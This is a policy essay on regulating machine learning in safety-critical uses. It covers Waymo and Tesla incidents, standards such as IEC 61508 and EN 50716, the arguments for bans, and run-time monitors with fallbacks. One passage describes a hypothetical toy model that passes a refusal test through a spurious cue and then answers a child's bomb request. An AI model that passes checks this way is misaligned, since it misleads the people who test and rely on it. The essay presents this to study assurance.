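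Human supervision is a poor remedy for such faults. The European Transport Safety Council warns in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that drivers pay less attention as these systems become more capable. A driver who has not needed to intervene for months is badly prepared to take over when the cameras fail in fog.

Tesla has since begun to remove the driver. On 3 September 2026 it started commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The inquiry concerns Tesla's paperwork and technical data, and is not a finding that the car is dangerous.

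### Waymo's repeated recalls

Waymo has also had failures that its injury figures hardly show. By December 2025, a school district in Austin had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that it had designed its software to avoid holding up buses, so a car could stop correctly, calculate that it might be blocking the bus, and drive on. The fault came from a design goal that conflicted with the law. The sensors worked throughout, so better image recognition would not have prevented it.

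Waymo recalled the software, which for a robotaxi fleet means updating it. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March.

A second repair failed on the freeways. NHTSA recorded at least 13 cases of Waymo cars driving onto closed freeways, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. Waymo suspended its freeway service in May 2026 and recalled 3,871 cars in June. After it returned to the freeways, three of its cars entered another closed construction zone, and one tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymos from all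 California freeways. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has a fix that works, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also stopped its freeway service in other states, and on 19 November it filed another recall before it had a fix.

Waymo says the November freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because workers had been in the zones. Every car in the fleet might share the fault, so waiting for an injury would have been a poor way to regulate it.

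These cases weaken the argument that shared faults matter less because an operator can correct every car quickly. Waymo updated its whole fleet the same day an empty car entered a flooded road in April 2026, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. But an update that reaches every car may not fix the fault, and in the school bus case this became clear only after months of further violations.

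A January 2026 collision in Santa Monica is harder to judge. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car, and a Waymo car slowed from 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before hitting the child. Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Federal investigators are still examining the case.

### Which operators and roads the record covers

Waymo's record on city streets in its five service areas is strong evidence against banning the service there. Assuming its passengers would otherwise have travelled in human-driven cars, a ban would have led to about 840 more injury crashes. Waymo also started the service without the 275 million failure-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to support a claim about deaths. Requiring those miles first would have prevented most of this benefit.

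Waymo's record is weaker evidence for releasing cars that are only slightly safer than people. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, so Waymo's cars were apparently much safer than average drivers before the service grew large. Nobody has yet tested the RAND scenario, in which mediocre cars go on sale everywhere and improve later.

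The comparison excludes freeways, so its numbers do not apply there. The freeway evidence is mainly of recurring violations, and it supports keeping driverless Waymos off freeways until the company can show that its correction works. The numbers also do not apply to Tesla or Amazon's Zoox, because neither has published enough mileage for outsiders to make the same comparison. Uber's crash is evidence against trials that rely on an inattentive supervisor, and Cruise's is evidence against any trial in which the operator controls what the regulator learns.

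Raw crash counts can make automated vehicles look more or less safe than they are. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year, while the company's crash rate per mile fell. The total rose because there were more Waymos in the city.

### How current rules state the required level of safety

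Britain and the United Nations have both chosen a good human driver as the standard. The United States has no federal standard for how an automated car must drive.

| Rules | Required level of safety | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least that of careful and competent human drivers, with safer roads overall | Passed, but the safety principles still need Parliament's approval |
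| UN regulation on automated driving | At least that of a competent and careful human driver, with no unreasonable risk | Not in force before the end of January 2027 |
| US federal rules | None for driving behaviour | NHTSA is developing requirements |
| California rules | No numerical level; a safety case and test mileage | Adopted in April 2026, with some parts taking effect later |

The UK government proposes to hold automated vehicles to the standard of careful and competent driving. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too low for a machine. The government answers that nobody has a measurable definition of a higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would delay cars that could save lives. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the safety principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

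Waymo's record gives some support to Britain's plan to judge cars by their behaviour. Passing a stopped school bus always breaks a rule but rarely hurts anyone, so a behavioural test can detect the problem long before it shows up in injury data. The government also assumes that cars that behave well in tests will make the roads safer, which only crash data can confirm. The Act partly provides for this by requiring a yearly assessment of the self-driving fleet's performance.

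The UN's vehicle standards forum approved its rules in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that they would take effect in about a month, but the United Nations treaty notice (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. A parallel global regulation for countries with other approval systems takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking.

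The UN rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Draft guidance lets manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, and doesn't presume that any method is better than another. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard using different definitions of competent and careful driving.

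In the United States, NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated cars and tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that he hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Congress has considered a different approach in the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have manufacturers certify their own cars with a safety case showing no unreasonable risk, and would let each deploy up to 90,000 vehicles instead of 2,500. A House subcommittee passed the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026) contrasts it with a Senate bill that would bar cars from operating outside the conditions their manufacturers had defined.

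California requires most manufacturers to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they apply to deploy. These miles provide almost no statistical evidence of safety, because at the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, an average driver has an 83 per cent chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The state's power to restrict fleets after deployment is a stronger protection. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists powers to limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, and the weather in which its cars may drive. With such powers, a regulator can bar a fleet from freeways but let it keep driving on city streets where it has a good record.

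## Prohibition: what it could cover and the arguments for and against it

A regulator who prohibits machine learning in a safety function does so because of the kind of technology it is, even if a particular product has done well. By contrast, California barred driverless Waymos from freeways because of their record there.

Few people want to ban machine learning from every safety-critical system. Most proposed bans would apply only to certain functions or techniques, or only for a limited period. Existing standards and laws mostly discourage machine learning or attach conditions to it.

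### Kinds of ban

The simplest ban covers a whole sector, such as all learned components in nuclear plants. A ban based on criticality might let a neural network predict when a train needs maintenance but not control its brakes. A ban on particular techniques might cover models that keep learning in service, or opaque models, whose workings nobody can follow. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well.

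A regulator can also ban machine learning from acting alone. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) calls for a human operator to oversee the model wherever a malfunction would be too dangerous, such as in medical devices and border control. Any of these bans can be a moratorium, which lasts until someone finds an adequate assurance method.

| Ban | Effect on a learned emergency brake |
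|---|---|
| All machine learning in cars | Manufacturers cannot sell it |
| Machine learning in the most critical functions | Depends on the brake's integrity level |
| Models that learn in service | Manufacturers can sell it with frozen parameters |
| Opaque models | Manufacturers cannot sell it unless engineers can interpret the network |
| Decisions without human approval | Manufacturers cannot sell it, because nobody could approve the braking in time |
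| Moratorium | Manufacturers must wait for an accepted method of assurance |

### What IEC 61508 and the railway standard discourage

A table of software methods in IEC 61508 marks "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" as NR, "not recommended", at SIL 2, 3 and 4. At SIL 1 the standard makes no recommendation for or against it. Engineers sometimes cite the standard as ruling out AI, but its wording is narrower than that.

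Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that this row concerns AI that reacts to faults in a control system. The standard's explanation of the term describes forecasting faults, correcting them and supporting maintenance. The next row discourages dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running. On this reading, the row does not apply to a neural network that performs one of a system's normal functions. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the chipmaker Analog Devices, gives the broader reading that the standard recommends against any AI above SIL 1.

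The text supports Braband and Schäbe's view. But the current edition dates from 2010, before neural networks became the usual way to recognise images, so its omission of learned perception can hardly be read as permission to use it.

The older railway standard, EN 50128, had the same ambiguity. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) found that it mentioned AI only briefly, as a way to forecast and correct faults and plan maintenance, and did not really cover learned components. In November 2023, the European standards committee CENELEC replaced it with EN 50716, which removes the ambiguity. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023) marks "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" as NR at all four SILs, but not for software of "basic integrity", the grade below SIL 1.

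A railway developer can still use machine learning despite the "not recommended" mark, but must write down the reasons and persuade an assessor to accept them. If the developer instead uses one of the standard's approved combinations of methods, the assessor must accept the choice and checks only that the developer applied the methods correctly.

CENELEC bases the mark on four unsolved problems: incomplete training data, networks that nobody can analyse, the difficulty of checking that a network has learned the right function, and its sensitivity to tiny changes in an image. The committee was not confident that any existing or developing technique would solve these problems. It wrote that developers must overcome them before machine learning becomes a viable method under the standard, which is in effect a moratorium with no end date.

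Neither standard is about to change much in 2026. EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body, describes a draft amendment to EN 50716. The amendment would add clarifications but keep the recommendation as it is, because standards for AI in railways are still immature. It would also make clear that the table does not strictly apply to support tools. iTeh's *Railway Applications* lists uses for such tools, including prioritizing tests and searching code for errors.

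IEC 61508 may loosen more. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third edition. BSI, the British standards body, has published a draft that would allow some AI software if developers also follow a new ISO/IEC specification, part of which was still a committee draft in April 2026.

### How traceability can exclude machine learning

A standard can exclude machine learning without naming it. In EN 50716, CENELEC highly recommends traceability at SIL 1 and 2 and requires it at SIL 3 and 4, but acknowledges in its guidance that developers of learned software cannot provide the expected traceability from requirements to components.

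At SIL 4, a developer who gives written reasons can use machine learning despite the row that names it. The traceability row does not mention machine learning, but it is mandatory, so the developer cannot leave traceability out by giving written reasons. The developer could argue that linking requirements to training data and tests counts as traceability, but the assessor would have to accept a looser meaning of the word.

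Test coverage requirements have the opposite problem, because a network can meet them too easily. Engineers measure coverage partly by how many of a program's statements their tests execute. The code that runs a typical image-recognition network performs the same calculations on every image, so a test with a single photograph can execute nearly all of it. That test would provide almost no evidence that the network recognises pedestrians. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that, according to ISO/IEC guidance, such measures do not apply to AI.

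British nuclear regulation creates a similar barrier. Developers of a computer-based system must show that they produced it to an excellent standard, and must also have it independently assessed. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for the UK nuclear regulator, finds that both requirements are hard to meet for machine learning. Developers have little settled good practice to follow, and assessors can often do little more than test a trained model from the outside.

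### Laws on machinery, aircraft and nuclear launch

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but does not ban AI in safety functions. As *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* explains, the Act classes this use as high risk, so developers may sell such systems if they meet the Act's requirements.

The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 lets manufacturers sell safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, but only after an independent body has assessed them. That phrase describes a component that keeps learning in service better than it describes a network with frozen parameters, so the rule may not cover many of the learned components that manufacturers want to use.

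The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers only models that finish learning before approval, so an applicant cannot use it to get approval for a model that learns in flight. It deals with systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later.

The clearest prohibition concerns nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. In late 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. These rules cover the decision to launch but leave leaders free to consult an AI system first.

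| Rule | What it does | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Does not recommend AI for fault correction at SIL 2 to 4 | 2010 edition is current; the next is due in early 2027 |
| EN 50716 (railways) | Does not recommend machine learning at SIL 1 to 4 | Current since 2023; a draft amendment keeps the mark |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Requires independent assessment of self-evolving safety components | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
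| EASA guidance | Leaves out models that learn in service | Guidance only; formal proposals went to consultation in November 2025 |
| US defence act for 2025 | Calls for human control of nuclear decisions | Law |
| Biden–Xi agreement | Denies AI the authority to launch | Political agreement between two leaders |

### The argument for prohibition

The case for a ban is short:

1. People must not rely on a system for safety unless someone can assure it.
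2. Nobody can assure a machine-learning component.
3. Therefore, people must not rely on machine-learning components for safety.

The requirement for assurance is ordinary safety engineering. Most of the dispute is about whether anyone can provide it for machine learning.

Stanovsky and colleagues argue that nobody can predict a model's later behaviour from its test results, because regulators have no theory that links the two. They contrast this with crash tests, where a regulator can learn about many crashes from one. Because force equals mass times acceleration, a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. Nothing similar connects a network's answer on one image to its answer on the next.

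One example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it on six requests and, by chance, only the three dangerous ones contain the word "help". A model that has learned only to refuse requests containing "help" passes with a perfect score, then answers a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". A larger test does not remove the problem, because the model may learn some other accidental pattern.

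Adelard describes a difficulty that can be stated as a dilemma. If engineers could state the right answer for every possible input, they could probably write an ordinary program instead of using AI. If they can't, they have no complete specification to check the AI against.

Mary Cummings, a defence analyst, makes a narrower argument about generative AI, such as the language models behind chatbots. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, reports her view that these systems are too inaccurate and inconsistent for any safety-critical use, and that they should have no influence over the control of any weapon. She also notes that developers released them after largely skipping levels 4 to 6 of the US military's nine-level scale of technology readiness, which cover testing in increasingly realistic conditions. Generative AI had no military research and development, compared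 with 30 years for drones.

Cummings's point about readiness is more persuasive. Engineers can often reduce inconsistency by turning off the randomness in a model's output, but they cannot make up for missing tests as easily. But her point supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban, because developers could still do the testing.

### Whether anyone can assure a learned component

Stanovsky and colleagues are right that a benchmark loses its value when developers keep adjusting a model until it passes. They go too far in claiming that nobody can be certain about deep learning "to any extent". Clinical trials, one of their examples of successful regulation, can show that a drug is safe enough before anyone fully understands how it works, because researchers test it on people like those who will take it.

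The same method can work for a learned system if the test cases are a fair sample of its use and nobody has tuned the system to them. Waymo's record on city streets comes close to meeting these conditions. Researchers found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and they needed no theory of how its networks recognise a cyclist to do so. Carchidi writes that even the most capable models cannot be trusted without human supervision where failure would cause harm. This is hard to reconcile with Waymo's record, although Waymo also uses conventional code and remote staff. He cites a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when several Waymo cars stopped in the street at dead traffic signals. The incident shows a weakness in unusual conditions but does not invalidate the crash figures.

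But Waymo gathered this evidence by putting cars on the road, so the evidence could not have satisfied a regulator who demanded assurance before release. It also does not show that the same network would be safe in another car.

Assurance also depends on how much safety a function needs. According to Braband and Schäbe, accepting a system on its record requires 3 million hours of failure-free operation for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A fleet of 10,000 test cars would need about eight weeks to reach the SIL 1 figure and 15 years to reach the SIL 4 figure. A railway with 200 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need three years for SIL 1 and 300 years for SIL 4.

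The claim that nobody can assure machine learning is therefore close to true at SIL 4 if operating experience is the only evidence, but much weaker at SIL 1. This fits IEC 61508, which leaves SIL 1 open. Because their fleets are small, railways also have some reason to be stricter than carmakers.

Engineers normally reserve a system's budget of random failures for its hardware. Braband and Schäbe propose giving a neural network part of that budget, because nobody can predict the network's individual errors, and requiring its developers to show that it stays within its share. They still want assessors to examine the model itself, because a record large enough to show this is so hard to collect.

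In 2020, some researchers knew of no published complete safety argument for any AI application. Two years later, Borg and colleagues published one for SMIRK, although only for a simulated car. A ban based on the current lack of assurance methods needs regular review because such methods may be developed.

### What a ban costs

One objection to demanding assurance is that existing practice often lacks it too. For example, nobody has assured human drivers to any integrity level. Stanovsky and colleagues reply that the law can hold people to account and deter them, whereas punishing an AI system cannot reform it. But courts and regulators can punish the company that runs the system, and California's regulators have already done so by suspending Cruise's permits and restricting Waymo.

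A strict demand for assurance would also have grounded the first software-controlled aircraft, because nobody could show by testing that the software met its reliability target. Defenders of a ban can fairly reply that assessors had a documented link from each requirement to the code in place of a measured failure rate, and that they have no such substitute for a neural network.

Whether a ban saves lives depends on what people use instead. In the invented country, banning the learned brake leads to 50 more deaths a year if manufacturers fit nothing in its place, but 50 fewer if they fit the older radar brake.

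Some benefits of machine learning are hard to get any other way. Adelard suggests that robots could enter parts of nuclear sites that are dangerous for people and help clean up old plants. A ban would leave workers to do some of these jobs. Adelard does not measure these benefits, so they are a reason to study particular uses but do not yet show that a ban would do more harm than good.

Requiring human approval instead of prohibiting machine learning is often still a ban in practice. For example, nobody can approve an emergency stop within a second or two. Where there is more time, the operator must still be able to recognise a wrong answer. Adelard warns that companies often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for errors that are hard to spot. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise the risk that operators will approve everything, but leave it to future research.

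### Tasks that no conventional program can do

A ban on machine learning would prevent some tasks from being automated. For example, nobody knows how to write a reliable pedestrian detector by hand, so a manufacturer barred from using a learned one would have to rely on simpler sensors or on the driver.

Engineers can sometimes remove the need for a task that machine learning would otherwise perform, as they have on some railways. Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues (2024), writing from the French rail safety authority, point out in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* that driverless metros have run in Kobe and Lille since the 1980s without machine learning. These metros do not have to recognise signals by sight, because track equipment communicates with equipment on the train.

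A railway might use machine learning to run driverless trains on existing track, where the signals are coloured lights meant for human eyes. The train needs a camera and a neural network to read them. A ban would force the operator to either keep drivers or equip the line with signals that trains can read without machine learning. Equipping a short metro line may be practical, but on a national network the operator would have to repeat the work on every stretch of track.

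Boucault and colleagues set out conditions for approving such trains instead of calling for a ban. In France and the rest of the EU, authorities approve a whole vehicle or a whole fixed installation, never an algorithm by itself. In their example, a network detects obstacles on the track. The train brakes for a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, but speeds up if the network detects smoke, because stopping near a fire is dangerous. Mistaking a person for an animal does no harm, since the train brakes either way, but mistaking a person for smoke could be fatal. The assessor therefore needs evidence about only a few kinds of error, which is easier to provide than a complete definition of a person.

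This weakens Adelard's dilemma, because engineers who cannot specify every right answer may still be able to specify which wrong answers are dangerous. Showing that those errors are rare enough is still hard, and Boucault and colleagues leave open how many tests it would take.

### Defining the banned technique

A lawmaker who wants to ban AI has to define it, and common definitions cover too much or too little. *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, from the British engineering institution IET, defines AI as "software used to solve problems that it was not specifically programmed for". An inspector would have trouble applying that definition to a particular product. What people call AI also changes over time. Analog Devices notes that people no longer use the term for handwriting recognition.

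A ban on "AI" could also cover expert systems, although people write their rules by hand and can read them. "Machine learning" is more precise but still very broad. Braband and Schäbe compare neural networks to linear regression, the school method of fitting a straight line through points on a graph. Engineers routinely fit such lines when they calibrate sensors. A ban on all behaviour fitted to data would cover a temperature sensor with two fitted parameters as well as a network with millions.

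A ban on learned components would also allow code written by a language model, even if the model had introduced a subtle mistake, because the finished code is an ordinary program that an assessor can read and trace. Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more of this code.

Defenders of a ban can avoid most of these problems by basing it on properties instead of names. A rule could require that a system's behaviour stays fixed after approval, that engineers can trace each safety requirement to its implementation, or that they can explain any output. A fitted line and a small decision tree would pass, and a large network would fail the last two tests. Unlike a ban by name, such a rule would also allow a future kind of network if researchers made it traceable.

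### A duty to use the safer tool

If machine learning becomes the safer option, refusing to use it may be negligent. Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at a German sensor manufacturer, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to other safety engineers, that today he would have to defend using AI in a safety system. He thinks he might someday have to defend not using it, because it would have prevented an accident. He adds that some people think that day will never come, while others think it has already come for simpler applications.

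British law already has the basis for such a duty in ALARP. Suppose engineers improve the learned brake until total deaths fall to 260 a year, 40 fewer than with the radar brake, for an extra $5 per car per year. For 30 million cars, the annual cost is $150 million, which is less than the $200 million benefit of preventing 40 deaths at $5 million each. ALARP would therefore require manufacturers to fit the learned brake, which a ban would forbid.

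Defenders of a ban can answer that a duty to use the safer tool applies only once someone has shown that it is safer. The figure of 40 lives is assumed in the example, but a real manufacturer would have to estimate it from tests, which may miss the rare conditions in which the brake is dangerous. This is a good reply before there is a long service record, but it weakens as the record grows, and a ban that ignored new evidence would eventually conflict with the duty to reduce risk.

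### Whether a ban would lead to better methods

Supporters of a moratorium can also argue that developers will not study safety properly while they can sell products without doing so. In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) set out to test a related suspicion, that researchers were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems faster than they were studying the dangers.

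A search of 16 conferences and journals on safety, software and machine learning found 140 relevant papers from 2015 to 2020. Of these, 38 used machine learning in designing safety-critical systems and 36 studied the safety of systems that contain it, so the search did not find the expected gap between use and safety research. Another 74 used machine learning as a tool for analysing safety, with a few papers counted in more than one group.

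Askarpour and colleagues then found the gap they had suspected at two conferences on intelligent vehicles and transport. In six years, one had published no papers on the safety of learned components, and the other only a couple. They concluded that their suspicion would have been correct before 2020, when safety research increased, and that research on cars was still lopsided. They searched the transport conferences more broadly than the others, which probably enlarged the gap. The survey also ends before the publication of SMIRK's safety case and ISO/PAS 8800, so it is weak evidence about research in 2026.

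Even if safety research was neglected, a ban might not correct this. The railway standard has discouraged AI in safety functions for years, yet CENELEC wrote in 2023 that no generally recognised good practice had emerged. The car industry had no such restriction and got a dedicated standard in 2024. Carmakers have far more money and reason to use cameras, so the comparison proves little, but it doesn't support the idea that a ban produces the missing methods. Carchidi instead proposes funding them directly, with the US government spending $1.5 billion over five years on systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules.

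### Where narrow bans survive

The case for a narrow ban is strongest for models that keep learning while they perform a safety function. An assessor can examine only the version present at approval. To approve a model that keeps changing, the assessor would have to know that every possible change is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Boucault and colleagues add that investigators must be able to reproduce what a system did before an accident, which requires the system in the same state and a recording of its inputs. Such a ban would restrict developers little, because they could still collect data in service, retrain the model elsewhere and submit the new version for approval.

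A ban also makes sense at the highest integrity levels when a learned component would be the only protection against a disaster that could kill many people, because no feasible test can show that the component is reliable enough. The case for a ban is weaker if a conventional safeguard can prevent the disaster when the component fails.

Where an interpretable or conventional system works equally well, a ban on opaque models does not reduce safety, and it makes accidents easier to investigate. Rudin's rule includes this condition. A ban that ignored performance would sometimes require a less safe product.

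Human control of nuclear launch is justified for other reasons. AI Frontiers points out that there are no data from nuclear wars to train a model on, and that an enemy would try to manipulate its inputs. A mistaken launch is irreversible, so nobody could release such a system gradually and withdraw it after the first failure. Keeping people in charge sacrifices little, because nuclear weapons mostly have large targets chosen in advance. As new missiles cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten, there may be pressure to relax the rule, but a shorter warning does not make a machine's judgement easier to test.

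A general moratorium is harder to defend, because it applies the same rule to systems that inspect welds, drive trains and guide missiles. A regulator who imposes a moratorium on a particular function should say what evidence would end it and when it will next be reviewed. CENELEC's four problems are a useful start, but the committee has not defined how complete training data must be, or how resistant a network must be to small changes in an image, before it would consider the problems solved.

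## Keeping safety independent of the learned component

Engineers can also design a system so that a learned component's mistakes do not cause accidents. The learned component performs the task, and a simpler mechanism, which engineers can assure by conventional methods, overrides it before it does harm. Littlewood and Strigini preferred this kind of solution for ordinary software in 1993.

*Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex flight controller alongside a second one that uses the control laws of the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier, simpler design. The standards organisation ASTM calls this approach run-time assurance and sets out requirements for using it in aircraft, mainly drones, in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

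### One control cycle

Suppose a learned controller regulates a chemical reactor whose temperature must never exceed 200 °C. Once a second, the controller reads the sensors and proposes a heater setting. A monitor checks the temperature, and a switch passes the proposed setting to the heater as long as the temperature is below a threshold. When the temperature reaches the threshold, the switch disconnects the learned controller and connects a fallback, a short program that turns off the heater and opens the cooling valve.

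The threshold has to be below 200 °C because recovery takes time. Suppose the reactor heats up by at most 0.5 °C a second, the monitor and switch need two seconds to act, and the cooling needs another 20 seconds to stop the rise. The temperature can climb by 1 °C before the fallback takes over and, if the rise slows steadily, by another 5 °C afterwards. The threshold can therefore be no higher than 194 °C, and a careful engineer would set it lower.

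Once the temperature passes the threshold, the fallback may bring it down far enough for the learned controller to resume, or may hold it between 194 and 200 °C. If the temperature goes above 200 °C, the arrangement has failed. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. They must also check the monitor's inputs, for example by rejecting a compass heading of 400 degrees.

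Designers must then work out where the protection applies. For each fallback, they find the set of conditions R in which they can show that it keeps the system safe. For each monitor, they find the set M in which they can show that it detects misbehaviour. The system may operate only in the conditions

D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

where at least one fallback and at least one monitor work. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, a paper by members of the group that revised the standard, explain that developers who find a gap must build another monitor or fallback, or forbid operation there.

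One of ASTM's examples is a system on some US Air Force F-16s that monitors the flight path and takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot pulls the aircraft clear and then returns control to the pilot. The example involves no machine learning; the component that nobody can fully assure is the pilot, because pilots occasionally become disoriented or lose consciousness.

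### Checking outputs and checking states

The reactor's monitor checks the state of the system. It could instead check the heater setting the learned controller outputs and block any setting that breaks a rule.

Winther and Fredriksen point out that checking states gives the AI more freedom than checking outputs. The AI may do anything that keeps the temperature below the threshold, and the monitor intervenes only at the last possible moment. A monitor that checks outputs rejects every decision outside its rules, even one better than any a conventional controller would have made. But it can stop a bad command before the command takes effect, which matters when the state changes quickly, as when a car is about to swerve into a cyclist.

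Either kind of monitor may need to predict what will happen next. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to do this. Engineers can calculate a set of safe states in advance and have the monitor keep the system inside it, or the monitor can repeatedly simulate what the fallback would do from the current state and intervene while the fallback can still succeed. Some systems change the learned controller's command only as much as safety requires, instead of switching completely to the fallback.

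### Adding AI to an existing plant

Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, argue that using AI safely does not always require the AI itself to be safe. For example, a car can use AI for adaptive cruise control if a separate function prevents collisions. They suggest building that function from lidar or radar and simple rules, and keeping the car in its lane with sensors that follow a cable under the road. Keeping safety independent of the AI can therefore require new infrastructure, since somebody would have to lay the cable under every road.

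They describe two ways to upgrade an existing plant. In one, the plant already has a control program and a separate safety function, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Engineers add a learned controller and a monitor, which selects in every cycle whether the learned controller or the old program will run the next cycle. The safety function is unchanged, so engineers need to show only that neither the learned controller nor the monitor can interfere with it. The monitor and the old program serve reliability by keeping the learned controller from triggering shutdowns too often.

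In the other upgrade, the plant has no separate safety function, and the old control program has been keeping it safe. Engineers then have to support three claims:

1. The monitor detects that the system has left its defined bounds and transfers control to the old program before the state becomes unsafe.
2. The old program, once it has control, can avoid an unsafe state.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old program fail.

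Winther and Fredriksen think that control theory can support the claims about detection and recovery, and that safety engineers regularly make arguments like the one about interference. But the old program's good record is weak evidence that it can recover the plant from a dangerous state, because that record comes from when it controlled the plant itself. It would now take over only when the AI had already brought the plant close to danger. Winther and Fredriksen accept that engineers must show the program still works in this role. They add that the approach depends on how fast the plant can change state.

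Because the monitor does not depend on how the AI works, they would even let the AI keep learning in service. This is compatible with a ban on models that learn while performing a safety function, as long as a separate function keeps the plant safe.

### What a shared blind spot does to the accident rate

Suppose the planner in a car proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours, and a monitor misses one in 10,000 of these. If the monitor's misses have nothing to do with the planner's mistakes, the accident rate is

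1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million hours

This arrangement also reduces the amount of testing. To show the same rate at 95 per cent confidence by driving the complete car, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without an accident. If it tested the parts separately, it would need about 3,000 hours without a dangerous proposal and 30,000 staged dangerous cases without a miss.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the dangerous cases blind both the planner and the monitor, perhaps because low sun dazzles a camera that they share. The rate becomes

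1/1,000 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/10,000) ≈ 1 in 100,000 hours

which is a hundred times worse. Improving the monitor hardly helps, because even one that never missed any of the other cases would leave the rate at 1 in 100,000 hours.

To get back to even 1 in 5 million hours, the manufacturer would have to reduce the shared cases to one in 10,000 dangerous proposals. Confirming this on the road would require about 30,000 dangerous proposals. At one per 1,000 hours, collecting them would take 30 million hours, as long as the test of the complete car. Staging cases is quicker, but it works only if the tester thinks of the ones that make both fail.

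In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) see no feasible way to confirm that two such systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with separate versions of a program. Tests can support only modest confidence in independence.

Engineers therefore look for shared causes of failure in the design. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), IEC 61508 requires them to analyse how the learned component and its monitor could fail together, or how one could make the other fail, and to remove the causes. If the two are independent enough, the learned component no longer counts as safety-related, and the monitor must meet the integrity level the component would have needed. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that separating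 the two on a diagram does not make them independent. It lists shared sensors, power supplies, processors, memory and timing among the things to examine. A shared weakness, such as both performing poorly in fog, is much harder to find than a shared power supply, which an engineer can trace from the wiring.

### Layers of protection and the problem of perception

In Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, which they call the dependability perspective, engineers expect learned components to fail and trust them as little as possible. The main obstacle to limiting that trust is perception, but a drone that must stay inside a permitted area is easy to guard because ordinary navigation equipment can locate it. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German design for a cargo drone that ends its flight if it crosses the boundary, to keep it from flying over populated areas.

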